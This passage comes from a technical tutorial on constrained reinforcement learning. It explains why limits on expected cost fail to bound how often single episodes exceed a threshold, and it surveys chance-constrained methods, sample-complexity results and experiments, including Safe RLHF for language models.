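Any of the violation bounds can replace Signed(K). For an agent with zero violation, Signed(K) is at most 0. With K = 10,000, H = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1,224, and the total realised cost is at most about 21,224. (Zero violation itself holds only with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05 in both places, the total stays within 21,224 with probability at least 90%.)

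The average cost per episode is then at most 2.12, and the extra 0.12 shrinks like 1/√K. The signed count is enough for someone who cares about the total, such as an operator who pays one electricity bill for a fleet of electric cars.

### The number of episodes above the limit

Suppose all costs are whole numbers. An episode that exceeds the limit of 2 then costs at least 3, so if the total is 21,224, there can be at most 7,074 such episodes. The agent could therefore exceed the limit in 70% of its episodes without contradicting the zero-violation theorem. An agent that always takes route two from the first section exceeds it in 6,667 episodes on average.

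This cap does not hold when costs can be fractional. A policy that costs 2.1 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 1.995, so it satisfies the zero-violation condition but exceeds the limit in 95% of its episodes.

Algorithms that do violate the limit in expectation start from a worse position and approach the same cap. For the five-state problem of the earlier sections, with whole-number costs and OptCMDP's bound H²√(S²AK) without constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

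| Episodes K | Violation bound | Chance term | Share of episodes that may exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 866,000 | 12,000 | 96% |
| 100 million | 8.7 million | 122,000 | 69.6% |
| 10 billion | 87 million | 1.2 million | 67.0% |

The share tends to two thirds, and no amount of further learning brings it lower.

### Markov's inequality and its price

The figure of two thirds comes from Markov's inequality, which says that a cost X that is never negative satisfies

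P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

To see why, replace every cost below a with 0 and every cost of a or more with a. No cost goes up, so the new average, a × P(X ≥ a), is at most the original average. If the expected cost is 2 and a = 3, then P(X ≥ 3) is at most 2/3.

The mean alone can't give a better bound, because a cost that equals a with probability E[X]/a and 0 otherwise, as in route two, meets it exactly. We can still lower the cap on the number of exceeding episodes slightly, from 7,074 to 6,667 + 122 = 6,789, by applying the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to that number rather than to the total cost.

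By Markov's inequality, an algorithm that limits expected cost can also limit the exceedance probability. Setting the limit on expected cost to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 instead of 2 keeps that probability at most 1%. The algorithm doesn't have to change, but the new limit is 67 times stricter and excludes policies that were never dangerous. For example, route one always costs 2, so it never exceeds 3, but the agent may now take it in at most 1.5% of its episodes.

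Learning also becomes much slower. A zero-violation algorithm needs a strictly safe policy, whose safety gap can't be larger than the limit, so even a policy that never incurs any cost now has a gap of only 0.03. In the OptPess-LP theorem, the number of episodes until the main regret term falls to an average of 1 per episode rises from 94 million to about 417 billion, and the cap on episodes that use the safe policy rises from 1.9 million to 4.2 billion.

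### What the variance adds

Markov's inequality has to allow for the worst distribution with a given mean. Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. For a cost with mean μ,

P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

The small example from the first section shows the difference. There, the agent takes two steps, each step costs 0 or 1, and the limit is 1. Three agents share one occupancy measure and an expected cost of 1:

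| Agent | Variance | Markov's bound | Cantelli's bound | Actual exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first choice | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a new coin at each step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Does the opposite of its first choice | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

For a threshold a above the mean cost μ, Cantelli's bound is lower than Markov's exactly when the variance is below μ(a − μ), which is the variance of a cost that equals either 0 or a and has mean μ. So it improves on Markov's when costs cluster around their mean, but not when most episodes have zero cost and a few have a high cost.

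How much it helps depends on how the cost arises. Suppose each of ten steps costs 1 with the same probability, independently of the others, and the agent must exceed a total of 2 in at most 1% of its episodes. These are the highest expected costs that each method permits:

| Information about the cost | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Mean only (Markov) | 0.03 |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | 0.086 |
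| Full distribution | 0.47 |

Markov's inequality therefore demands an expected cost about 16 times lower than necessary, and knowing the variance removes only part of that excess.

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) introduces an algorithm for expected-cost limits and discusses how a user could get a guarantee for single trajectories from it. If total costs follow a normal distribution, keeping the mean three standard deviations below the limit leaves only about a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. Without the normal assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that this chance is at most 10%. The method also needs a value for the standard deviation. If it is unknown, the paper suggests an upper bound that adds up the largest possible standard deviation of every step. For ten steps with costs of 0 or 1, this bound can be as high as 5, which makes the margin 15 and rules out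 a limit of 2. The paper acknowledges that a different kind of algorithm is necessary when the margin doesn't fit.

Adding a variance limit to the linear program for a CMDP doesn't work either, because the three agents in the table have the same occupancy measure but different variances.

### Why optimal policies sit at the limit

An agent whose expected cost was well below the limit would have some protection from bad luck. But the constrained problem rewards the agent for giving that protection up. Say that the limit binds if removing it would allow some policy π′ to earn more than the optimal policy π*. This π′ must have an expected cost above τ, since otherwise π* wouldn't be optimal. Now suppose the expected cost of π* were below τ. The agent could then play π′ with a small probability g and π* otherwise, choosing g so small that the expected cost

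C(π*) + g (C(π′) − C(π*))

stays within τ. This mixture would earn more than π*, which is a contradiction. So whenever the limit binds, C(π*) equals τ exactly.

If the distribution of realised costs is roughly symmetric, about half of the episodes of such a policy end above the limit. With whole-number costs the share is somewhat lower, because some episodes land exactly on the limit. For example, ten independent steps that each cost 1 with probability 0.2 have an expected cost of 2. About 32% of these episodes end above 2, 30% end exactly at 2, and 38% end below it. For 1,000 steps with a cost probability of 0.025 each and a limit of 25, the share above the limit is about 45%, and it approaches half as episodes get longer. Asymmetric distributions can move the share either way, to 33% in the earlier example of an agent that goes left a random number of times and to 67% for route two.

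Low regret forces a learning agent to the limit as well. By strong duality, no policy has a Lagrangian value above R(π*) at the optimal multiplier λ*, so

R(π*) − R(πₖ) ≥ λ* (τ − C(πₖ)).

The agent therefore loses at least λ* in reward for each unit of expected cost it leaves unused, so its total unused cost over all episodes is at most Regret(K)/λ*.

In the two-course example of the primal-dual section, the risky course costs 4, the safe course costs 0, the limit is 2 and λ* is 1/4. Suppose an algorithm has a regret of √K = 100 over 10,000 episodes. Its total expected cost is then at most 100/λ* = 400 below the total limit of 20,000, which is an average of at least 1.96 per episode. The algorithm therefore takes the risky course in at least 49% of episodes on average. In this problem, a good regret bound implies that about half of the episodes exceed the limit.

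Pessimistic algorithms shrink their margin over time, so it soon gives little protection against single episodes that exceed the limit. If episode costs are normally distributed, a margin of 0.1 standard deviations leaves 46% of episodes above the limit. Reducing that to 1% takes a margin of 2.3 standard deviations, and keeping the margin that large would make regret grow in proportion to K.

### The same episodes, a different count

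In the two-course example, a primal-dual agent with a step size of 0.1 ends up alternating between the courses. Another agent tosses a fair coin before every episode, like the one in the first section. Over 10,000 episodes they compare as follows:

| | Alternating agent | Coin-tossing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of each policy | 4 or 0 | 2 |
| Positive-part violation | 10,002 | 0 |
| Episodes above the limit | 5,001 | 5,000 on average |
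| Total realised cost | 20,004 | 20,000 on average |
| Total realised cost above the limit | 10,002 | 10,000 on average |

The second agent's number of risky episodes has a standard deviation of 50. In almost half of runs, the agent with zero violation exceeds the limit more often than the alternating agent.

The last row applies the positive part to each realised cost before summing. The expected value of this total excess is at least the positive-part violation, because averaging first lets a policy's low-cost episodes offset its high-cost ones. An upper bound on the positive-part violation therefore does not bound the expected excess. For example, when H = 10, a policy with an expected cost of 2 and zero violation can still have an average excess of up to 1.6 per episode, which it reaches if its cost is 10 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise.

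The alternating agent's disadvantage is that it concentrates the risk in known episodes, whereas the coin-tossing agent's episodes are all equally risky. Someone who could inspect the alternating agent's policy before episode k would know whether that episode would cost 4.

### Regret on realised totals

Some papers define the violation with realised costs from the start. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) studies an agent that acts for T steps without restarting, with a limit on the average cost per step. Its example is a wireless transmitter that should use little power while keeping its average queue of data packets short. The paper defines the cost regret as the agent's total realised cost over T steps minus T times the limit.

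However, their theorem bounds only the expected value of this regret, at order T^(2/3) for their algorithm UCRL-CMDP. The expectation averages over all possible runs, so the theorem doesn't give a high-probability bound on the cost of any single run.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the total realised violation at order √T with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The agent's state includes a running total of its violation, which sets the penalty per unit of further cost. The penalty is zero while the agent has a surplus, rises in proportion to the accumulated excess, and stays at 2/γ once the excess is above √T.

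Because the running total never resets, a long period of low cost can still offset a period of high cost. Suppose the limit is 0.2 per step and T is 100,000. An agent that incurs no cost for the first 80,000 steps and a cost of 1 at every step after that has a total realised violation of 0. If we divide its run into pieces of ten steps, each of the last 2,000 pieces has a cost of 10, five times the limit of 2. Yu and colleagues' setting has no episodes, so this isn't a defect of their theorem. But using realised costs limits the cost of a single episode only if the total resets at the start of each episode.

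### Experiments that report the spread

Most experiments in this field report average costs. Vignola and colleagues, for example, plot costs averaged over evaluation trajectories. A few studies also report how costs vary between episodes.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) compared their method, which tracks the remaining cost allowance within the episode, with baselines that included CPO and Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms TRPO, PPO and SAC. CPO updates a neural-network policy in small steps while keeping the estimated expected cost within the limit. The Lagrangian versions adjust a multiplier, as in the primal-dual section. Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and ran 100 trajectories for each trained policy in most of their tests. Their box plots show medians, quartiles and outliers as well as means.

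On a task in which a pendulum must swing up while avoiding a range of angles, CPO and the Lagrangian methods all produced some trajectories that exceeded the limit, while the policies that tracked the allowance produced none.

The double pendulum task is more surprising because its movement is deterministic, so the spread in costs doesn't come from randomness in the environment. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their costs therefore varied widely, and a few trajectories looked like those of unconstrained TRPO. Averaging over starting positions lets low costs offset high ones within a single policy, just as the signed count lets them offset each other between policies.

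In a harder set of tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit there to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO lowered the average cost but not the variance of the cost, and they regularly broke the limit. The method that tracks the allowance also had a few violations.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the spread in numbers. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on the total cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and computed the mean cost and the average cost of the ten most expensive episodes. This second figure estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level. If it is within the limit, at most a tenth of episodes can be above the limit. These are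 some of their results, averaged over three training runs each:

| Method | Task | Mean cost | Average of the worst tenth | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| OQ-SAC | PointPush1 | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointPush1 | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 48 | 116 | 25.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Ant | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,909 |

PointGoal1 and PointPush1 are navigation tasks among hazards, and Ant is a running task with a speed limit. OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's method, which penalises an estimate of the tail of future costs.

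The first three rows have mean costs within the limit, but worst-tenth averages of three to eight times the limit. For OQ-SAC on PointPush1, Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio of the worst-tenth average to the mean as 10.2. This ratio can't be above 10 when costs are never negative, so the excess must come from rounding. A ratio this close to 10 means that the worst tenth of episodes accounted for almost all the cost, which is the pattern of route three, with rare episodes that have very high costs.

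The evidence in these three rows is limited. The policies that met the mean limit on navigation tasks had learned almost nothing about the task, with rewards of 2.9 or less. Policies with rewards of about 25 on PointGoal1 also exceeded the mean limit, so we can learn little from them about what an expected-cost guarantee would leave uncontrolled.

One test in PointGoal1 directly measured how often episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25 with different numbers of hazards. It used a single OQ-SAC training run for each number. With one hazard, 10% of episodes exceeded the limit, and those episodes cost 41 on average. With two hazards, 6% exceeded it, but the worst ten episodes averaged 116. Since four of those ten were within the limit, the other six must have averaged at least 177. With eight hazards, 66% of episodes exceeded the limit, and the policy still earned about as much reward as with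 one.

### Can training shrink the tail?

Methods that target the tail predate these measurements. Yinlam Chow and colleagues put a limit on CVaR in a 2018 paper on percentile risk, and WCSAC (2021) extended the idea to SAC by estimating the distribution of future costs and penalising its upper end. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate exploration policy to WCSAC, because penalising the tail can make an agent too cautious to find good behaviour. OQ-SAC adapts that approach.

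On the running tasks, this worked well. OQ-SAC kept the worst-tenth average within the limit in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. Tetteh and Fleming's version of WCSAC succeeded on two tasks, but its reward on one of them, Ant, was negative. On another task, Hopper, its worst-tenth average was 180. Penalizing the predicted tail evidently doesn't guarantee that the measured tail will stay within the limit. WCSAC predicts discounted future cost from a given state and assumes that this cost is normally distributed.

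Lowering the limit on expected cost during training also helped. Guaranteeing a worst-tenth average of at most 25 from the mean alone requires a mean of at most 2.5, as in the calculation with Markov's inequality. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, however, training targets of 10 and 5 were low enough for SAC-Lagrangian to reach a safe tail on two running tasks. Its reward on one of them, HalfCheetah, was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. PPO-Lagrangian didn't reach a safe tail on HalfCheetah at any target. Each setting had only one training run, so these results show that a modest reduction can be enough, but not how often.

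Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on navigation, including penalties on the tail of the cost distribution and, as in Sootla and colleagues' method, adding the remaining cost allowance to the state. None worked. In the 17 configurations they evaluated on PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the reward towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

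Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the tail can be controlled when the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC earned high reward and stayed within the limit in every evaluation episode. On PointButton1, another navigation task, some safe episodes earned high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe. They caution that this is a correlation across eight tasks, and that the successes were all running tasks and the failures all navigation tasks.

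### Language models and safety averaged over prompts

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies an expected-cost limit to language models. It trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harmfulness, then fine-tunes the language model to maximise average reward while keeping the average cost over prompts and responses under a limit. An episode is one response, and its cost is assigned at the last token. The multiplier is updated using a moving average of the cost model's outputs. These costs can be negative, which weakens the guarantee further because Markov's inequality no longer applies. If 1% of responses have a cost of −100 and the rest have a cost of 1, the average is −0.01, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though 99% of its responses exceed it.

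Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting between prompts "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They tested Safe RLHF on two small models, counting a response as safe if its cost was at most 0. For Alpaca-7B the average cost was −12.5, far below the limit, but 9% of responses were still unsafe. For Llama3.2-3B the average was −6.9 and 23% were unsafe. GPT-4, judging responses to a different mix of prompts, rated only about half of them safe for either model. Their alternative, RePO, penalises the positive part of each response's cost, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. It reduced the unsafe shares to 4% and 9%. Peng and colleagues were testing their own method, and the cost model that scored the responses was also used in training, but GPT-4 also rated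 RePO's responses as safer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a training method that provides one with high probability. That probability corresponds to 1 − δ, and the guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model can satisfy it and still give harmful answers to some prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a newer method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

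## Limiting the probability that an episode exceeds the threshold

An algorithm that limits expected cost can also limit the exceedance probability through Markov's inequality, but only by keeping expected cost far lower than necessary. The agent can avoid this by tracking the cost accumulated so far in the episode. The exceedance probability then becomes an expected cost itself, so the algorithms from the earlier sections apply to it.

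### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

Suppose that all costs are whole numbers and that the agent knows the cost of every state-action pair. It starts each episode with an allowance b = τ and subtracts each cost it incurs. If a cost is larger than the remaining allowance, b becomes "exceeded" and keeps that value until the episode ends. The budget state is the pair (s, b). The next budget state depends only on the current one, the action and chance, so the process on budget states is also an MDP.

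A new cost replaces the original one. It is 1 at the step where the agent enters the exceeded level and 0 otherwise, so its total over an episode is 1 if the realised cost is above the limit and 0 if not. The expected value of this total is therefore the probability of exceeding the limit, and the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit of α on expected cost.

Yu and colleagues cite an earlier use of this idea, a 2011 paper by Xu and Mannor that tracks accumulated reward to solve chance-constrained MDPs.

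Any bound for CMDPs now says something about single episodes. Let Pₖ be the exceedance probability of the policy in episode k. The positive-part violation of the enlarged process is

Σₖ [Pₖ − α]₊,

and if this is at most B, the average number of episodes above the limit is at most αK + B. Zero violation means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays has an exceedance probability of at most α.

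Tracking the remaining allowance enlarges the state space. With 5 states and a limit of 2, the allowance has four levels (2, 1, 0 and exceeded), which makes 20 states. This hardly matters for a known process, since the linear program with A = 3 and H = 10 grows from 150 unknowns to 600. The effect on the learning bound is larger. The OptCMDP bound, in the form that Liu and colleagues use, contains √(S³), and four times as many states make this factor 4^1.5 = 8 times larger. The bound then guarantees that the average of [Pₖ − α]₊ is at most 0.01 only after about 2.4 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This calculation is naive because it assumes the agent must learn about the same state separately at each allowance level.

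### What a policy loses by ignoring past costs

Suppose a delivery van makes one trip that costs 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. For a second trip, the agent chooses between a fast route, which earns 1 and costs 1, and a slow route, which earns and costs nothing. The total cost may exceed 1 with probability at most α = 0.1.

An agent that ignores the cost of the first trip takes the fast route with a fixed probability x. It exceeds the limit with probability x/2, so keeping that probability to 0.1 requires x to be at most 0.2, which gives an expected reward of at most 0.2. An agent that knows its remaining allowance takes the fast route whenever the first trip was free, since this cannot exceed the limit. When the first trip cost 1, it takes the fast route with probability 0.2. Its probability of exceeding the limit is also 0.1, but its expected reward is 0.6. No policy satisfies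 the condition from Markov's inequality here, because it requires an expected cost of at most 0.2 and the first trip alone costs 0.5 on average.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about a stricter type of limit, where ignoring accumulated cost forces policies "to be overly conservative or to risk violating the budget". It also notes that the enlarged state space needs only the pairs of state and accumulated cost that can occur, which can be far fewer than all combinations.

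Ignoring past costs also makes the optimisation harder. In the earlier problem with one state, two steps and a limit of 1, the agent chooses at each step between an action that costs 1 and one that costs 0. If it takes the costly action with probability x₁ at the first step and, independently, x₂ at the second, it exceeds the limit with probability x₁x₂. The policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) never exceed the limit, but their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), does so a quarter of the time. The set of policies that never exceed the limit is therefore not convex, and methods that improve a policy incrementally can get stuck in one part of it.

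The feasible set is convex when randomised policies can depend on the allowance, because the exceedance probability is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged process. The midpoint of the two safe policies is now the agent from the first section that tosses a coin and then does the opposite, so it never exceeds the limit.

The earlier result about corners of a linear program also applies here. With one chance constraint, the agent needs to randomise in at most one budget state at one step. The van randomises only when it has used up its allowance.

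### Where the computation becomes hard

Papers describe chance constraints as NP-hard even though they reduce to linear programs, because the linear program can be enormous. A limit of 2 needs four levels, but a limit of one billion, which takes only ten digits to write, needs more than a billion. Computation time is therefore polynomial in the limit but exponential in the number of its digits.

Haase and Kiefer (2014) studied how far one can improve on this in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*. A typical question is whether a project has a strategy that stays on budget with probability at least 0.85. They prove that answering such questions is PSPACE-complete for processes without cycles, which include every H-step process once the step number is part of the state. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP. For processes with cycles it is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time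 algorithm solves every case. Even when the plan is fixed, checking whether it stays on budget with a given probability is NP-hard.

The smallest possible exceedance probability is the smallest expected cost of an ordinary MDP. A deterministic policy on the budget states achieves it, so randomisation can't lower it. The only difficulty is the number of budget levels.

Forbidding randomisation adds a separate difficulty when the agent must also maximise reward. Suppose the agent reaches state i with probability pᵢ, where a risky action earns rᵢ and always exceeds the limit. The best deterministic policy takes the risky action in a set of states whose probabilities add up to at most α and whose total expected reward is as large as possible. Finding this set is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, even though the allowance has only two levels. An agent that may randomise can take the risky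 action in the states with the highest rᵢ until it has used up α, randomising in the last one.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives efficient approximation algorithms for deterministic policies under several kinds of cost limit, including limits on expected cost. The algorithms don't handle chance constraints, because the problem is then "provably inapproximable" and finding even one feasible policy is NP-hard.

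In practice, the agent rounds every cost up to a multiple of a grid width and rounds the limit down. If a policy's rounded cost stays within the rounded limit, its true cost stays within the true limit. With ten steps, a limit of 2 and a grid width of 0.01, there are 202 cost levels, and rounding adds at most 0.1 to the cost of an episode. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the rounded problem can exclude policies whose episodes often end just below the limit.

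### Bounding the exceedance probability from data

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the rounded allowance to learn a safe policy from data. Their episodes never end, but later costs and rewards count for less because each step multiplies them by a discount factor. We again write H for the effective length, 1/(1 − discount factor). Costs far in the future have almost no weight, so the method cuts off the episode at a finite step and reserves a small part of the limit for the costs after it.

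Let vₕ(s, b) be the probability that the agent uses up its rounded allowance if it is in state s with allowance b at step h. For a fixed policy that takes action a there,

vₕ(s, b) = Σ p(s′|s,a) vₕ₊₁(s′, b′), summed over all next states s′,

where b′ is the allowance after the agent has paid the rounded-up cost. At the cut-off, v is 1 if the allowance is exhausted and 0 otherwise. Working backwards to the first step gives the exceedance probability of the rounded process, which is never lower than the true one.

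The agent doesn't know p, so it draws n next states for every state-action pair and computes the observed frequencies p̂. It then considers every distribution p that is close enough to p̂ to be plausible:

Σ p̂(s′) ln( p̂(s′)/p(s′) ) ≤ ( (d − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(SA/δ) )/n,

where d is an upper limit on the number of possible next states. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the order of its arguments matters. In this order, the set can include distributions that give some probability to next states the agent has never seen. At every step of the backward calculation, the method uses the worst distribution in the set, the one with the highest exceedance probability. If the sets contain the true transitions, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is an upper bound for every policy at once. This matters because the agent chooses its policy after it has looked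 at the data.

The method needs less data because it shares samples across allowances. The distribution of the next state depends on s and a but not on the remaining allowance, so one confidence set per original state-action pair serves every allowance and every step. In Lu and Yi's main experiment, the rounded allowance has 198 levels, and the agent has to estimate 880 distributions instead of the 174,240 needed if each budget state were treated separately. An earlier paper on the same kind of budget, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), calls having to learn a separate safety table for each allowance a "seemingly big price to pay". Lu and Yi's planner still has to compute such a table for each allowance, but this takes no additional samples.

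The error in the exceedance probability also grows slowly, like √H for an episode of H steps, because Lu and Yi add up the divergences along the episode and take a square root only when they convert the total into a difference in probability. If we bounded the error of each step separately and summed the bounds, the error would grow like H.

### How much data this takes

The last step is to choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose upper bound is slightly below α. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved". The theorem compares the result with the best policy that has a safety margin, meaning that its exceedance probability in the rounded process is at most α − m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy has a true exceedance probability of at most α and earns at most ε less than this comparator, if the total number of samples is at least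 of order

d S A ( H³/ε² + H/m² ),

up to logarithms. The first term in brackets is the usual requirement for learning to earn reward, and is the same as for an ordinary MDP. The second is the price of the chance constraint.

The hard problems that Lu and Yi use for their lower bound explain the second term. In each state, the agent has to find the one safe action, since all the others have a slightly higher probability of failure at each step. The failure probability per step is of order 1/H, and the difference between the actions is of order m/H, which adds up to about m over an episode. The variance of one observation is about 1/H, so detecting a difference of m/H takes about (1/H)/(m/H)² = H/m² samples per state-action pair. With d held fixed, the lower bound has the same two terms as the upper bound, apart from logarithms.

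The margin determines the cost. It can't be larger than α, and if it equals α, the comparator must never exceed the rounded limit. Yi, Lu and Wu (2026), in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, present an older method that needs much more data. It estimates the transitions, simulates every deterministic policy in the estimated model, keeps those that stay within the limit often enough, and returns the one with the highest reward. Lu and Yi translate its requirement into S²AH⁴(1/ε² + 1/m²). For S = 5, A = 3, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, without constants, logarithms and d, the two methods compare as follows:

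| Safety margin m | Lu and Yi | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 million samples | 7.6 billion samples |
| 0.001 | 152 million samples | 750 billion samples |

The theorem of Yi and colleagues also requires that no policy's exceedance probability lie too close to α, and that the distribution of total cost be sufficiently smooth near the limit. Otherwise a small error in the transitions could move many episodes across the limit. Simulating every deterministic policy is possible with five states and three actions, which give 243 policies, but not with 176 states and five actions, which give about 10¹²³.

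Lu and Yi's theorem also has restrictive conditions. The agent must know the costs and rewards and have a simulator that it can query for any state and action (a generative model). Each state-action pair may lead to only a few next states, at most a known number d that doesn't grow with the problem. The theorem covers deterministic policies and assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best certified policy, although Lu and Yi prove that exact planning is NP-hard. The rounding can also rule out a good policy. Route one from the first section always costs exactly 2, which is within the limit of 2, but a test that rounds costs up and the limit down would reject it in every episode.

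### Regret under a chance constraint

Neither theorem covers an agent that learns while acting, since the simulator lets the agent make all its mistakes before the first real episode. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published regret bound for online learning with a chance constraint on an episode's total cost. The newest online results still use expected cost. They include Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm from February and *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (October 2026), which sums the amounts by which the mean costs along the agent's path exceed a limit on each step.

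The closest result is probably in *Cautious Bayesian MPC* (2020), which studies a controller that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with sampled model parameters. It bounds the number of unsafe learning episodes by a multiple of the regret, so the share of unsafe episodes goes to zero. But it again defines an unsafe episode using an expectation.

The reduction fills this gap to some extent, because OptCMDP on the budget states is an online algorithm and its theorem bounds Σₖ [Pₖ − α]₊. The bound also improves a great deal if the agent shares its data. In the OptCMDP proof, the overshoot in an episode is at most the error in the estimated expected cost, and each step contributes the error in the transitions multiplied by an estimate of the cost still to come. Two things change in the enlarged process. The cost still to come is now a probability, so it is at most 1 instead of H. And if the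 agent pools its visits to a state-action pair over all allowances, the error in the transitions is the same as in the original process. Adding up as before gives a leading term of order

H√(𝒩SAK),

where 𝒩 is the number of possible next states, and the number of budget levels no longer appears. In the five-state problem with 𝒩 = 5, the average of [Pₖ − α]₊ falls to 0.01 after about 75 million episodes instead of 2.4 trillion, again ignoring constants, logarithms and the term that doesn't depend on K. The bound on reward regret keeps its H². Nobody seems to have published this as a theorem, but it needs no new technique as long as costs are known whole numbers.

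Zero violation is harder to get. It needs a strictly safe policy, and the safety gap of the enlarged process is at most α because no exceedance probability can be below zero. Suppose α is 0.01, a safe action never exceeds the limit and earns nothing, and a risky action earns 1. After trying the risky action 10,000 times, the agent can't reliably tell whether that action exceeds the limit with probability 0.010 or 0.011. To be safe if the probability is 0.011, it has to take the safe action about 9% of the time. If the probability is actually 0.010, this loses about 900 units of reward over 10,000 episodes. The loss was about 100 in the zero-violation section's similar problem, which had a limit of 0.5 and the largest possible gap.

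### A battery on a power network

Lu and Yi tested their method on a simulated power network, the IEEE 14-bus system, with a battery at one node. There are 176 states, each a combination of the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand, and the agent chooses among five rates of charging or discharging. Rewards measure operating benefit, and the cost is positive whenever a transmission line is overloaded. The constraint allows the discounted total cost to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of episodes.

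The comparison method limits expected cost instead. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 is enough to guarantee the 15%. Both methods chose from the same 145 simple rules for running the battery, and the expected-cost method could also draw one of several rules at random before each episode. Lu and Yi ran 60 trials for each sample size. The chance-constrained method did as follows:

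| Samples per state-action pair | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that found the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 3,500 | 60 | 0 |
| 3,750 | 60 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

The expected-cost method returned no policy in any trial with up to 10,000 samples per pair, but it returned one in all 60 trials with 20,000 or more. It probably needs this many samples because a bound on expected cost has to allow for rare episodes with very high costs, while a bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold counts each such episode only once, however high its cost.

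The best rule under the chance constraint earned a reward of 4.464. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.045, the best possible reward is 4.455, only 0.2% less, even with perfect knowledge of the process. In a smaller synthetic problem with ten states, the chance-constrained method earned 4.400 and the expected-cost method 3.908, about 11% less. Episodes that exceed the threshold in that problem usually have costs well above it, up to twice as much, so an expected-cost limit based on Markov's inequality forces the agent to exceed the threshold much less often than the chance constraint requires.

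All 599 policies that the chance-constrained method returned in the storage experiment met the constraint under the true model. 5,000 samples per pair were enough, although the proof requires roughly 10 billion with the margin of 0.0035 that Lu and Yi used. The larger number is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm will find a good policy. The safety guarantee holds for any sample size because the upper bound on the exceedance probability is valid with any amount of data.

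The 145 rules depend on the battery, the time and the demand, but not on the cost so far. The experiment uses the allowance only to check the rules, so the results don't show how much reward the agent could gain by acting on it.

### Learning without a model of the process

Such a calculation is rarely possible in problems with continuous states or neural-network policies, and the usual approach is to adjust the policy by gradient steps. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) require that the agent stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − α. They say that most work uses expected costs, probably because no formula for the gradient of this probability was available, and they provide one.

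Lu and Yi use the basic estimator for their own model-free algorithm. The agent runs many episodes and, for each one that exceeds the threshold, adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions it took. The average over all episodes, counting the others as zero, points in the direction that makes exceedances more likely, so the agent updates its policy in the opposite direction. At α = 1%, only about one episode in a hundred contributes to the estimate, and the estimate becomes noisier as α shrinks. Chen and colleagues' second formula reduces this noise.

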